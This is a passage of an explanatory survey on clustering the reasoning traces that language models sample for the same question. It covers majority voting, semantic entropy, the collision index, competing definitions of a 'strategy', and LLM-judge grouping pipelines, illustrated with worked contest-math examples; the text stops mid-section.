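# Telling distinct solution strategies from noise by clustering sampled reasoning traces

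## Why repeated answers disagree and what counting them hides

Methods for clustering reasoning traces sort the solutions that a large language model writes when it answers the same question many times. A reasoning trace is the text the model produces in one run while working towards an answer. Two traces for the same question rarely match word for word, and they often end in different answers. They may differ in wording, in slips (local errors such as wrong arithmetic or a forgotten case), or in strategy, which is the central idea a trace uses to try to solve the problem. Researchers cluster traces to separate these sources of difference, mostly on mathematics and science questions, where they can check the answer. The older and far more common practice is to ignore the traces and count the final answers.

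### How one prompt produces many traces

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole trace s for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

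P(s | x) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same trace every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature favours the most likely tokens, and raising it gives the others more of a chance. Many set-ups also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Only the random seed needs to change between runs.

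A single sampled token can change the rest of a trace, because every later token depends on it. If a trace on a counting problem happens to open with the question of which colour is left over, it will probably go on to count case by case, but a different opening word might have led to another method. A token sampled in the middle of a multiplication may change only a digit. Both tokens are picked at random, and the sampling procedure does not distinguish a choice of method from a mistake.

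### Voting on the answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put this variation to use. Their method, self-consistency, samples m traces r₁, …, rₘ, reads off the final answers a₁, …, aₘ and returns the most common one:

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when trace i ends in answer a, and 0 otherwise. The traces do not appear in the sum. Wang and colleagues treat each trace as an optional route to an answer, and the vote counts how many traces reach each answer. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of that period, voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

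The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct reasoning processes, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. Wrong answers should scatter because there are many ways to go wrong and only one right answer. The share of samples that the correct answer needs to win the vote depends on how much the wrong answers scatter. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the two extremes. A correct answer that appears in only 20% of samples can still win if the other 80% all differ from one another, but it needs more than half the samples if the wrong answers are all identical.

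More sampling does not help in the second case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong but the right one is still possible, the accuracy of the vote approaches 0, while the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches 1.

### Grouping the answers by meaning

Voting needs answers that match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. For free-text answers, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the measure further.

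The procedure has three steps. First, sample several answers to the question (Farquhar and colleagues used ten in their main experiments). Second, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question; a language model judges the entailment. Third, compute the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. When the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in the group can be used instead. The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

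Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 in natural logarithms. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33, which better reflects how unsure the model is.

Semantic entropy predicts errors better than entropy over wordings does. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement even when they are only one sentence long. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, the procedure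 separated answers with the full date from those with only the year, and so registered uncertainty where there was probably none.

Semantic entropy groups answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which left no reasoning to compare. Applied to the conclusions of long traces, the same procedure would group two traces whenever they reached the same answer, even if their reasoning differed. Farquhar and colleagues also limit their claim to arbitrary errors, those that change with the random seed, and say that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

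### One problem, four traces

A problem used in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much final answers leave out. It is problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A, an American school contest, and the task is to count the different towers 8 cubes high that a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube out.

One solution lines up all nine cubes and takes the first eight as the tower. Each line-up gives one tower, and each tower comes from exactly one line-up, because the cube left over can only go in ninth place. So the number of towers equals the number of line-ups, 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260. Another solution counts the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube. Leaving out a red cube gives 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 towers, a blue one 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420 and a green one 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560, which add up to 1260. When Yang and colleagues asked models for multiple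 strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also reached 1260 by different routes. Gemini used the one-to-one mapping between line-ups and towers, while GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ = 6561 colourings of the tower and subtracted those that use too many cubes of some colour.

We can add two wrong traces, both invented for illustration. The first works through the cases but forgets the last one, and answers 280 + 420 = 700. This is a slip, because the same strategy carried out in full gives 1260. The second finds the 1260 line-ups of nine cubes, argues that the leftover cube could be any of three colours, and multiplies by three to get 3780. Its arithmetic is correct, but its argument is wrong because the ninth place in the line-up already determines which colour is left over. This is a different line of argument, and it leads to a different answer even when carried out without a slip.

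Suppose a model produces ten traces. The batches below are invented as well, and the entropy uses the share of samples in each group.

| Ten traces | Winner of the vote | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 reach 1260, 3 forget the last case (700) | 1260 | 0.61 |
| 7 reach 1260, 3 multiply by three (3780) | 1260 | 0.61 |
| 10 use the one-to-one mapping | 1260 | 0 |
| 5 use the mapping, 5 go through the cases | 1260 | 0 |
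| 10 multiply by three | 3780 | 0 |

The first two batches have the same vote and the same entropy, but their errors need different fixes. Rechecking the cases corrects the traces that answered 700. The traces that answered 3780 multiplied correctly (3 × 1260 = 3780), so rechecking their arithmetic doesn't help, and someone has to challenge the claim that the leftover colour is a free choice.

Unanimous answers are no easier to interpret. If ten traces all use the mapping, an error in that one idea would affect them all. A batch split between the mapping and the casework is better evidence for 1260 because the two derivations check each other. Every answer in the last batch is wrong, even though the batch has the lowest possible entropy.

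### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Real models produce many batches like that last one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that 15 further samples all repeat in meaning. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a science question set, semantic entropy separated correct answers from ordinary, inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

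Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the link between agreement and correctness on harder questions, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not log model versions, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In Ding's smaller rerun, which logged versions, gpt-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than those of a smaller model in the same family, although the two models were equally accurate.

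Voting can therefore reduce accuracy on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models and found that the vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for one and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 and from 0.273 to 0.313, because a few questions gained a lot. The percentages count any loss, however small, and both models are weak. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed to show which questions to vote on.

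In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026), Althoubi tested whether reasoning itself makes wrong answers coincide. The study used Qwen3, an open-weight model family whose thinking mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in training data and much else. Althoubi ran Qwen3 at two sizes (8 and 32 billion parameters) in both modes, along with four other models, and drew eight samples from each for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, 74,944 samples in all. With thinking off, Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with about 6,300 with thinking on, so the contrast is closer to short versus long reasoning than to none versus some.

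The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the samples for one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For the cube problem, four wrong traces that answer 700, 700, 700 and 3780 give C = (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. C would be 1 if all four wrong answers were the same and 0 if all four were different. The average C over problems with at least two wrong samples was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons.

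| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off → on | 32B, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The two modes may fail on different problems, since thinking mode makes fewer errors and those that remain may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems to count, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction. A preference for a particular option letter, which Ding had found behind part of the agreement on multiple-choice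 questions, is also an unlikely explanation, because both modes used the same weights and prompt.

Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but thinking also leaves fewer problems where the spread of errors can decide the vote, which are those with fewer than half the samples correct. Althoubi found that the share of such problems fell from an average of 0.369 with thinking off to 0.136 with it on. In aggregate the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. On problems where only a minority of samples were correct, the vote still found the right answer less often for reasoning models (9.8% against 14.4%), though that difference could easily be chance. Weighting votes by confidence did not significantly beat the plain count in any of 280 combinations of method,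 model and benchmark.

The evidence for concentration is that the differences are consistently in the same direction. Four of the ten have confidence intervals that include zero, and the ten are not independent, since they come from two sets of weights answering the same problems. Althoubi also offers the result as the mechanism missing from Bahuguna's study, which goes too far because both of Bahuguna's models were ordinary instruction-tuned models with no thinking mode. Concentrated errors may well have caused the failures there, but something other than a thinking mode must have concentrated them.

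Althoubi compared only the final answers, not the traces. Two traces that both give the wrong answer 3780 probably made the same bad argument, but two that both choose the wrong option C may have nothing in common, since random wrong picks on a four-option question coincide a third of the time. A high collision index can come from a shared misconception, a slip that many traces repeat, or unrelated mistakes that end on the same letter, and telling these apart requires comparing the reasoning.

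## What makes two traces the same strategy

Sorting traces by strategy requires a rule for when two traces share one. For example, three traces might solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One factors it into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 to get the roots 2 and 3. Another gets the same roots from the quadratic formula, x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2. A third completes the square to get (x − 5/2)² = 1/4. Depending on the rule, these traces use one, two or three strategies.

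### Competing definitions

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions to a problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), problem setup (such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly) and viewpoint (such as coordinate geometry or synthetic geometry, which works without coordinates). Differences in wording, notation and layout do not count, though they can easily mislead. In one of the paper's examples, standard text measures rate two solutions that both rely on the discriminant as less alike than two that use different mechanisms but similar notation.

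Under this definition, factoring and the formula plausibly use different tools. Factoring relies on the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is, while the formula needs only the coefficients. But Lee and colleagues also tell their judge, the language model that sorts the solutions, to lean towards merging. It should usually group two solutions if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both, and it should merge doubtful cases too. Completing the square for the general equation ax² + bx + c = 0 produces the quadratic formula, so the traces using those two methods probably belong together, with factoring on its own. The instructions are still ambiguous in some cases. Lee and colleagues list slope as a ratio and slope as a trigonometric angle as different viewpoints, but these are arguably equivalent reformulations of one idea, which the judge is told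 not to separate.

Yang and colleagues, who studied the cube-tower problem, look for the decisive reasoning move, the step that determines the structure of the argument. This may be the insight that makes the problem tractable or a late step that completes the logic. They draw on Roza Leikin's framework for creativity and flexibility in human mathematics, and they explicitly place the flexibility people show in solving equations below the level of a strategy. By their standard, the three quadratic traces probably use the same strategy.

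The most formal definition comes from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, who use it to measure how strongly a model favours one strategy over others. Let R be the set of all correct reasoning paths for a problem, and write r ~ r′ when two paths have equivalent semantics. The strategies are then the equivalence classes R₁, …, Rₘ, and every path belongs to exactly one of them. This leaves open what "equivalent semantics" means, and Wu and colleagues offer two versions:

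- **Coarse-grained:** two paths match if they share a high-level idea, even if the details of the procedure differ. To find these strategies, Wu and colleagues ask a model to list abstract approaches to the problem without calculating anything.
- **Fine-grained:** two paths match if their individual steps are nearly the same. Here they sample some paths, split them into steps and treat each chain of steps that recurs across paths as a potential strategy.

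A model asked for abstract approaches to the quadratic could reasonably answer "solve it algebraically" or list all three methods. The fine-grained version separates all three. It might even separate factoring by guessing the numbers 2 and 3 from factoring by splitting −5x into −2x − 3x.

The fine-grained version is not quite an equivalence relation. Trace A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are too far apart to match. A path can also contain two recurring chains, which would put it in two classes. Judging traces in pairs, as Lee and colleagues' human annotators did, carries a similar risk, because the verdicts on A–B, B–C and A–C may be inconsistent.

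Whether two traces share a strategy also depends on the problem. If a long geometry problem ends in x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the choice between factoring and the quadratic formula is a detail of execution, and only a step-level rule would separate the traces. Yang and colleagues therefore define strategy families separately for each problem, without assuming that "casework" means the same thing in one problem as in another.

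### How finely to divide

If one grouping rule is finer than another, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a group of the coarser rule, it gives at least as many strategies. For the cube towers, Yang and colleagues list two families: the one-to-one mapping and the casework by leftover colour. The casework family comes with a note that it includes complementary counting and generating functions (polynomials whose coefficients give the counts), since a generating function only encodes the same cases in algebra. GPT-5.4's subtraction from all 6561 colourings therefore went into the casework family, though someone sorting by technique might well give it its own group.

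In an invented batch of ten correct traces, four use the mapping, three add up the cases, two subtract from 6561 and one uses a generating function. The last column of the table gives Simpson diversity, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of traces in group k. This is the chance that two traces drawn at random, with replacement, come from different groups. *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to test whether its training method preserves a variety of correct strategies.

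| Rule | Group sizes | Strategies | Simpson diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any way of counting arrangements | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Families of Yang and colleagues | 4, 6 | 2 | 0.48 |
| One group per technique | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0.70 |

The traces are the same in every row, so saying that a model found four strategies means little without the grouping rule. The rule also affects how we interpret disagreement. If the strategy is casework by colour, a trace that omits the green case and answers 700 contains a slip. If "casework over two colours" counts as a separate strategy, the same answer looks like the result of a different method. With one group per trace, no disagreement would count as a slip.

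Even a single team finds it hard to keep to one level of detail. One problem in the set of Yang and colleagues asks for the probability that a random walk of eight coin tosses, starting at 0, reaches 4 at some point. Their list has one family for casework on when the walk first reaches 4, and another for reading the path counts off Pascal's triangle. Both methods add up the same numbers. Of the 256 toss sequences, 16 first reach 4 on the fourth toss, 16 on the sixth and 14 on the eighth, for a total of 46. Pascal's triangle is a different way to write down the same cases, much like the generating function for the towers, but the list counts it as a separate family.

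A number theory problem from the 2024 AIME, another American contest, shows the same thing. It asks for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then for the smallest m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1. The prime is 17. The remaining work is to take each solution a modulo 17 and find a k that makes a + 17k a solution modulo 17² = 289. Yang and colleagues list direct binomial expansion and Hensel's lemma, a standard theorem for this task, as separate families. But the expansion gives

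(a + 17k)⁴ + 1 ≡ (a⁴ + 1) + 4a³ · 17k (mod 289),

and setting the right-hand side to zero gives exactly the equation that Hensel's lemma uses. The two families differ mainly in whether the solution invokes the theorem. Across 80 problems, Yang and colleagues count 217 families in human solutions, or 2.71 per problem, and that average depends on many choices like these.

Lee and colleagues worried instead that their judge would separate solutions that used the same strategy. In early trials with a simple prompt, it did so because of differences in notation, formatting or an extra verification step. They gave the judge a list of differences to ignore and added a final check in which it reconsiders every pair of groups. These changes make their counts conservative but may hide some real differences.

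Some problems also allow few distinct approaches. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. They found 9 among 1,319 GSM8K problems, 2,469 among 7,500 from the training set of MATH (a collection of competition problems) and 328 among 675 from OlympiadBench, a harder set. The GSM8K figure is probably too low, because their filter also removed problems whose solutions averaged under 300 tokens. Still, if all ten traces for an easy word problem land in one group, that may reflect the problem more than the model.

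### Wrong traces

Lee et al. and Wu et al. define strategies only for correct solutions. That is enough to measure variety but not to explain disagreement, because when a problem has one right answer, traces with different answers cannot all be correct. Yang et al. and Huang et al. also label incorrect traces, by the method attempted in each.

Yang and colleagues separately record which strategy a solution matches, whether its reasoning is valid and whether its result is correct. A solution can match a known strategy even if its reasoning is invalid, and valid reasoning can end in a miscopied result. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 tries to find the area where two triangles inside a regular hexagon overlap. It picks the wrong small triangles, uses circular reasoning, reaches the correct value of 15√3/32, tries to check it and then gives 3√3/8 as its final answer. The coders marked the solution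 invalid but still assigned it to the family of strategies that cut the figure into simple shapes and add or subtract their areas.

Huang and colleagues instruct their judge to summarize the strategy a trace attempts, without repairing its errors or crediting it with a method that isn't in the text. For wrong traces, the judge notes the failure in a separate field. It then groups the summaries without seeing the correctness labels, which the researchers apply afterwards. If the judge saw the labels, it might group wrong traces together simply because they are wrong.

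The rule against repairs affects how we group the invented trace that answered 3780. A judge that goes by the general outline could call it a failed attempt at the mapping, since both start from the 1260 line-ups, and treat the extra factor of three as a slip. If we describe only what the trace does, it needs its own group, because it never uses the one-to-one mapping.

Yang and colleagues' scheme handles this case less well. Their coders can mark a solution as novel if it matches no known family, but it gets a numbered family only if it is both valid and correct. A new but mistaken argument would therefore never appear as a strategy, even if ten traces shared it. That is reasonable for a study of how many valid strategies models can find, but anyone looking for rival lines of argument would need to number the mistaken ones too.

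### Several methods in one trace

The judges used by Lee and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues place each trace in exactly one group. The coders of Yang and colleagues also assign one label, using "uncertain" for solutions that are too vague or that overlap several families. Long traces don't always fit a single group or label.

Some traces change method partway through. On the AIME problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first looked for the solutions modulo 17 as powers of a single number, got some of them wrong, noted the error and found them by direct testing instead, then extended each one to a solution modulo 289. We could label such a trace by the method it starts with, the one that takes up the most text or the one the model finally settles on. The last rule suits studies of disagreement, because an abandoned attempt usually did not produce the answer. But it ignores the other methods the model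 tried, so it would undercount strategies in a study of variety. It also assumes that the final answer follows from something in the trace, which is not true of the hexagon example, where nothing in the text leads to 3√3/8.

Other solutions need several methods in sequence. All three families listed for the AIME problem begin by showing that p = 17. Yang and colleagues label a multi-stage solution by its dominant critical step, which determines the solution path. For this problem, that step is how the solution solves the equation modulo 289, so the shared opening does not affect the label. Coders still have to decide which step is dominant, and their decision could change with the set of solutions they compare.

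Methods can also differ at first and then merge. Huang and colleagues describe two correct ways to find the radius of the sphere inscribed in a tetrahedron whose opposite edges have equal lengths, √41, √80 and √89. One solution computes the volume with the Cayley–Menger determinant, a formula that needs only the six edge lengths. The other places the tetrahedron inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box, which is possible because 41 = 4² + 5², 80 = 4² + 8² and 89 = 5² + 8², and computes the volume from the coordinates of the tetrahedron's corners. Both find V = 160/3 and then the same radius, r = 3V/S = 20√21/63, where S is the surface area.

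Huang and colleagues treat these two routes as different strategies because they represent the tetrahedron differently. The fine-grained method of Wu and colleagues could group them because both end with the same chain of steps. Knowing both the difference and the overlap helps when checking an answer. Getting the same volume by both routes confirms it, but if both used the same wrong value for S, they would give the same wrong radius.

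### Strategy and reasoning style

Other papers classify models' general reasoning behaviors, such as checking results, exploring alternatives or backtracking. These papers often call such behaviors strategies, but they apply the same categories to many problems. Two traces for the cube towers can both use casework even if only one checks its counts, and traces with the same behaviors can rely on different arguments.

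In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived their categories from the traces themselves. A language model read the traces and proposed criteria, each with two opposite poles, such as top-down and bottom-up. Traces from three reasoning models on three benchmarks yielded 4,057 criteria. The team turned each criterion into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), clustered the embeddings and kept one representative from each cluster. This left six dimensions: analytical perspective, scope of approach, type of reasoning, development of ideas, focus of verification and approach to clarification. A language model then wrote a rubric for each dimension and assigned every trace to one of its two poles.

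The clusters in *The CoT Encyclopedia* contain criteria, and each trace gets six binary labels, which allows at most 2⁶ = 64 profiles across all problems. Four annotators reviewed 100 responses and found the results reasonable in 92–97% of cases, depending on the stage. The figure was 51% for an earlier scheme with four fixed behaviours (verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and working backwards from the goal). These ratings measure whether people find the descriptions plausible, which is a weaker test than checking whether each label is correct.

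The team's training experiments suggest that these habits depend heavily on how a model was trained. Training on multiple-choice instead of free-form questions shifted the measured patterns by up to 1.5 standard deviations, while changing the subject matter shifted them by less than 0.2. When the team told models to use the patterns most associated with correct answers, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. The score could not fall, however, because the team retried only questions that the models had first got wrong. The recommended patterns also did better than randomly chosen patterns on retries, which is a fairer comparison.

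*Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM* (2026) introduces a related method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, in which a language model compares traces from different reasoning models and describes the patterns that tell them apart. The method judges patterns by how well they predict which model wrote an unseen trace. Across 12 open-source models and tasks in mathematics, science and coding, it identified the source model with 80–100% accuracy when the models differed in size, base model family or subject focus. Adjusting the reasoning style of smaller Qwen3 models to match the largest one also raised their accuracy on GPQA by 3.3–5.7%. Because the method favours habits that stay stable within one model, its categories probably do little to explain why ten traces from the same model differ.

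## Sorting whole traces with a language-model judge

Applying a definition of strategy to hundreds of traces by hand is slow, so researchers usually leave it to a language-model judge. The judge can read all the traces for a problem together, read short summaries of them, or compare each trace with a list of known strategies. These set-ups differ in cost, in how much text the judge has to handle at once, and in whether the groups found for one model can be compared with those for another.

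### Grouping full traces

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort traces during reinforcement learning. The model samples several traces for each training problem and is then updated to make the correct ones more likely. This training tends to concentrate on a few dominant methods, so the researchers give more credit to correct traces that use a rare strategy. They sort every batch of eight traces to find out which strategies are rare.

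The judge is a larger model from the same family as the model in training (Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B, for example). It receives the problem and all eight traces, including their final answers, in a single query. Its instructions are to state its criteria before grouping, to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to put each solution in exactly one group. A second prompt, sent to an OpenAI model, reduces the judge's prose answer to a table of groups and their members, and a third turns the table into a list with one group number per solution. If solutions 1 and 5 share a method, 3 and 4 share another, and 2 uses a different one, the list is [1, 3, 2, 2, 1].

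This lets the judge reason freely while the training code still gets a list of fixed length. But if the judge leaves a solution out of its prose, the later steps can't find a group for it. The prompts repeat the instruction to check the total number of solutions, presumably because of such omissions.

The training code then multiplies each trace's credit by 1/f^α, where f is the size of its group and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a correct trace whose strategy appears in four of the eight traces gets half the credit it would get if it were the only one using that strategy. Wrong traces count towards f as well.

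Hu and colleagues adapt the criteria to the subject. Their physics prompt groups solutions by physical principle and ignores the choice of coordinates, and its example separates energy conservation, Newton's second law and the Lagrangian method. The medical prompt is much looser and leaves the judge to devise a classification from the most fundamental characteristics the solutions share. Since the judge sets new criteria for each batch, it might group two traces together in one batch and separate them in the next. This does little harm in training, where traces are weighted only relative to others in the same batch, but it makes the number of groups hard to compare across batches.

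Showing the judge the final answers is risky when the goal is to explain why the answers differ. If the judge uses the answers as a clue, it will tend to group traces with the same answer together. The groups will then seem to explain the answers even though they were partly based on them.

Long traces cause a more practical problem. Hu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write up to 20,480 tokens per trace, so eight traces could fill 163,840 tokens of the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues, who sort up to 64 solutions per problem, split the work into two passes:

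1. They discard solutions with a wrong final answer and divide the rest into chunks of at most eight.
2. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, partitions each chunk. For every group it returns a name, a description of the core idea in one or two sentences, and the numbers of the solutions in it.
3. They take one representative from each group and ask the judge, with the same prompt, to partition all the representatives together.
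4. Each solution joins the final group of its representative.

For 64 solutions, this takes eight calls and then a ninth. If every chunk yields two groups, the ninth call compares 16 solutions instead of 64.

The last call can correct only some of the earlier errors. If the judge splits one strategy into two groups within a chunk, it can still merge them when it compares the representatives. If it puts two strategies in one group, only one of them gets a representative, and the other is missing from the last call unless another chunk supplies a representative for it. A strategy that appears only once among the 64 solutions is therefore easy to lose, particularly if the prompt favours merging.

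The sorting itself is cheap. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per model for 150 problems with up to 64 solutions each, which is less than a tenth of a cent per solution if every problem has the full 64. Their solutions were short, at most 4,096 tokens, and they used batch processing. They also turned off the judge's reasoning because they found that more reasoning hardly helped.

One of their examples asks for the length of CD, the bisector of the angle at C, in a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Of 32 solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, six reached the correct answer, 4√10. All six first find that D divides AB into AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem (a general formula for a line from a triangle's corner to the opposite side), and one applies the law of cosines twice.

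Two of the four solutions that use the bisector formula also wrongly place the triangle's right angle at A instead of B. They never use this claim, so their answer is still correct, and a filter that checks only the answer keeps them. None of the six solutions takes the shortest route from DB = 4, which is to apply Pythagoras to the right-angled triangle DBC and get CD² = 4² + 12² = 160. Grouping the solutions can't reveal the missing strategy, because the judge is given only the solutions that the model sampled.

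### Counting strategies fairly

The number of groups tends to grow with the number of traces, so a model with 60 correct solutions has more chances to show a rare strategy than a model with 20. Lee and colleagues correct for this with strategy coverage, the expected number of different strategies in a random selection of k traces. Suppose the judge has sorted N traces into groups of sizes n₁, n₂, and so on. A selection of k traces misses group i only if all k come from the N − nᵢ traces outside it. Of the C(N, k) possible selections, C(N − nᵢ, k) do so. The chance of finding at least one trace from the group is 1 minus that share, and adding up these chances gives the coverage:

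cov(k) = Σᵢ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, k) / C(N, k)]

If ten traces fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of them.

| Group size | Selections that miss the group | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | C(3, 3) = 1 | 119/120 ≈ 0.99 |
| 2 | C(8, 3) = 56 | 64/120 ≈ 0.53 |
| 1 | C(9, 3) = 84 | 36/120 = 0.30 |

The sum is 219/120, or about 1.83, so three traces drawn from this batch will on average show fewer than two of its three strategies. If the same ten traces were split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the coverage would be 2.25, because no strategy would be rare. With k = 1 the coverage is always 1, and with k = N it equals the number of groups.

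Lee and colleagues use k = 16. Sixteen correct solutions by Qwen2.5-3B contained 2.30 strategies on average before reinforcement learning and 1.79 after 100 steps of GRPO, which scores each sample against the others for the same problem. For a fair comparison, they kept only problems that every version of the model solved at least 16 times. This excludes the problems the small model found hardest, where the results may differ. The formula also assumes the judge's groups are correct and can't account for strategies that none of the N traces used.

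### Summarising before grouping

Asking the judge to summarize each trace first removes most of the length problem. Huang and colleagues compared three training methods this way on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They sampled 16 traces per problem and method, 1,440 in all, and gave each one in full to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judge recorded each trace's main strategy, central mathematical representation, and main tools or theorems, along with a short outline and a compact label for the strategy.

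For each problem and method, Huang and colleagues then removed identifying information from the 16 summaries and shuffled them. The judge assigned each summary to one group and gave every group a name and a short justification, without knowing which training method had produced the traces or in what order the model had written them. They also hid the correctness labels, but they don't say whether they removed the field that notes how a wrong trace failed. If they left it in, the judge could tell which traces had failed.

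The judge summarizes each trace without seeing the others, so it can't choose details based on how the traces differ. In the tetrahedron problem, the summary "find the volume, then use r = 3V/S" would fit both the determinant solution and the box solution. The field for the mathematical representation is meant to preserve such differences. But if a summary omits the decisive step, the second stage can't recover it.

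Among correct traces, Simpson diversity averaged 0.219 for the team's own method, 0.146 for a competing hybrid method and 0.102 for GRPO. Even the highest figure is low, since splitting 16 traces 14–2 gives the same value. A 15–1 split gives 0.117. The comparison uses only one training run per method. The judge also grouped each method's traces separately, so it may have drawn finer distinctions for one method than for another, and its groups were not matched across methods.

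Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, also compare training methods, and they deal with the last difficulty by pooling strategies across methods. One OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, summarises the final approach of each response. Another, GPT-6.1-Sol, groups the shuffled summaries for each problem and is given neither the training method nor whether the answer was correct. All the strategies that led any method to a correct answer form a shared reference set for the problem. Each method's score is the average share of this set that it finds within k samples.

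With 32 samples, Yeo and colleagues' method found 62.2% of the strategies, compared with 58.9% for the best competitor and 51.6% for GRPO. They conclude that their method finds more distinct strategies and does not merely solve more problems, but the score reflects both. It averages over every problem that at least one method solved. If such a problem has only one known strategy, a method that solves it scores 1 and a method that fails scores 0, so higher accuracy alone raises the average. Lee and colleagues avoid this by drawing only from correct solutions. Yeo and colleagues' percentages also depend on which methods are compared, since adding a method that finds new strategies would enlarge the reference set and lower the other methods' scores.

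### Matching traces to human strategies

Yang and colleagues built a reference set that does not depend on the models, using solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. Two pairs of coders first labelled the strategies for 30 problems, settled their differences by discussion and applied the resulting scheme to the other 50. The 80 problems include some with only one posted solution, to see whether models would find alternatives.

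For each solution by a model, the coding then works as follows:

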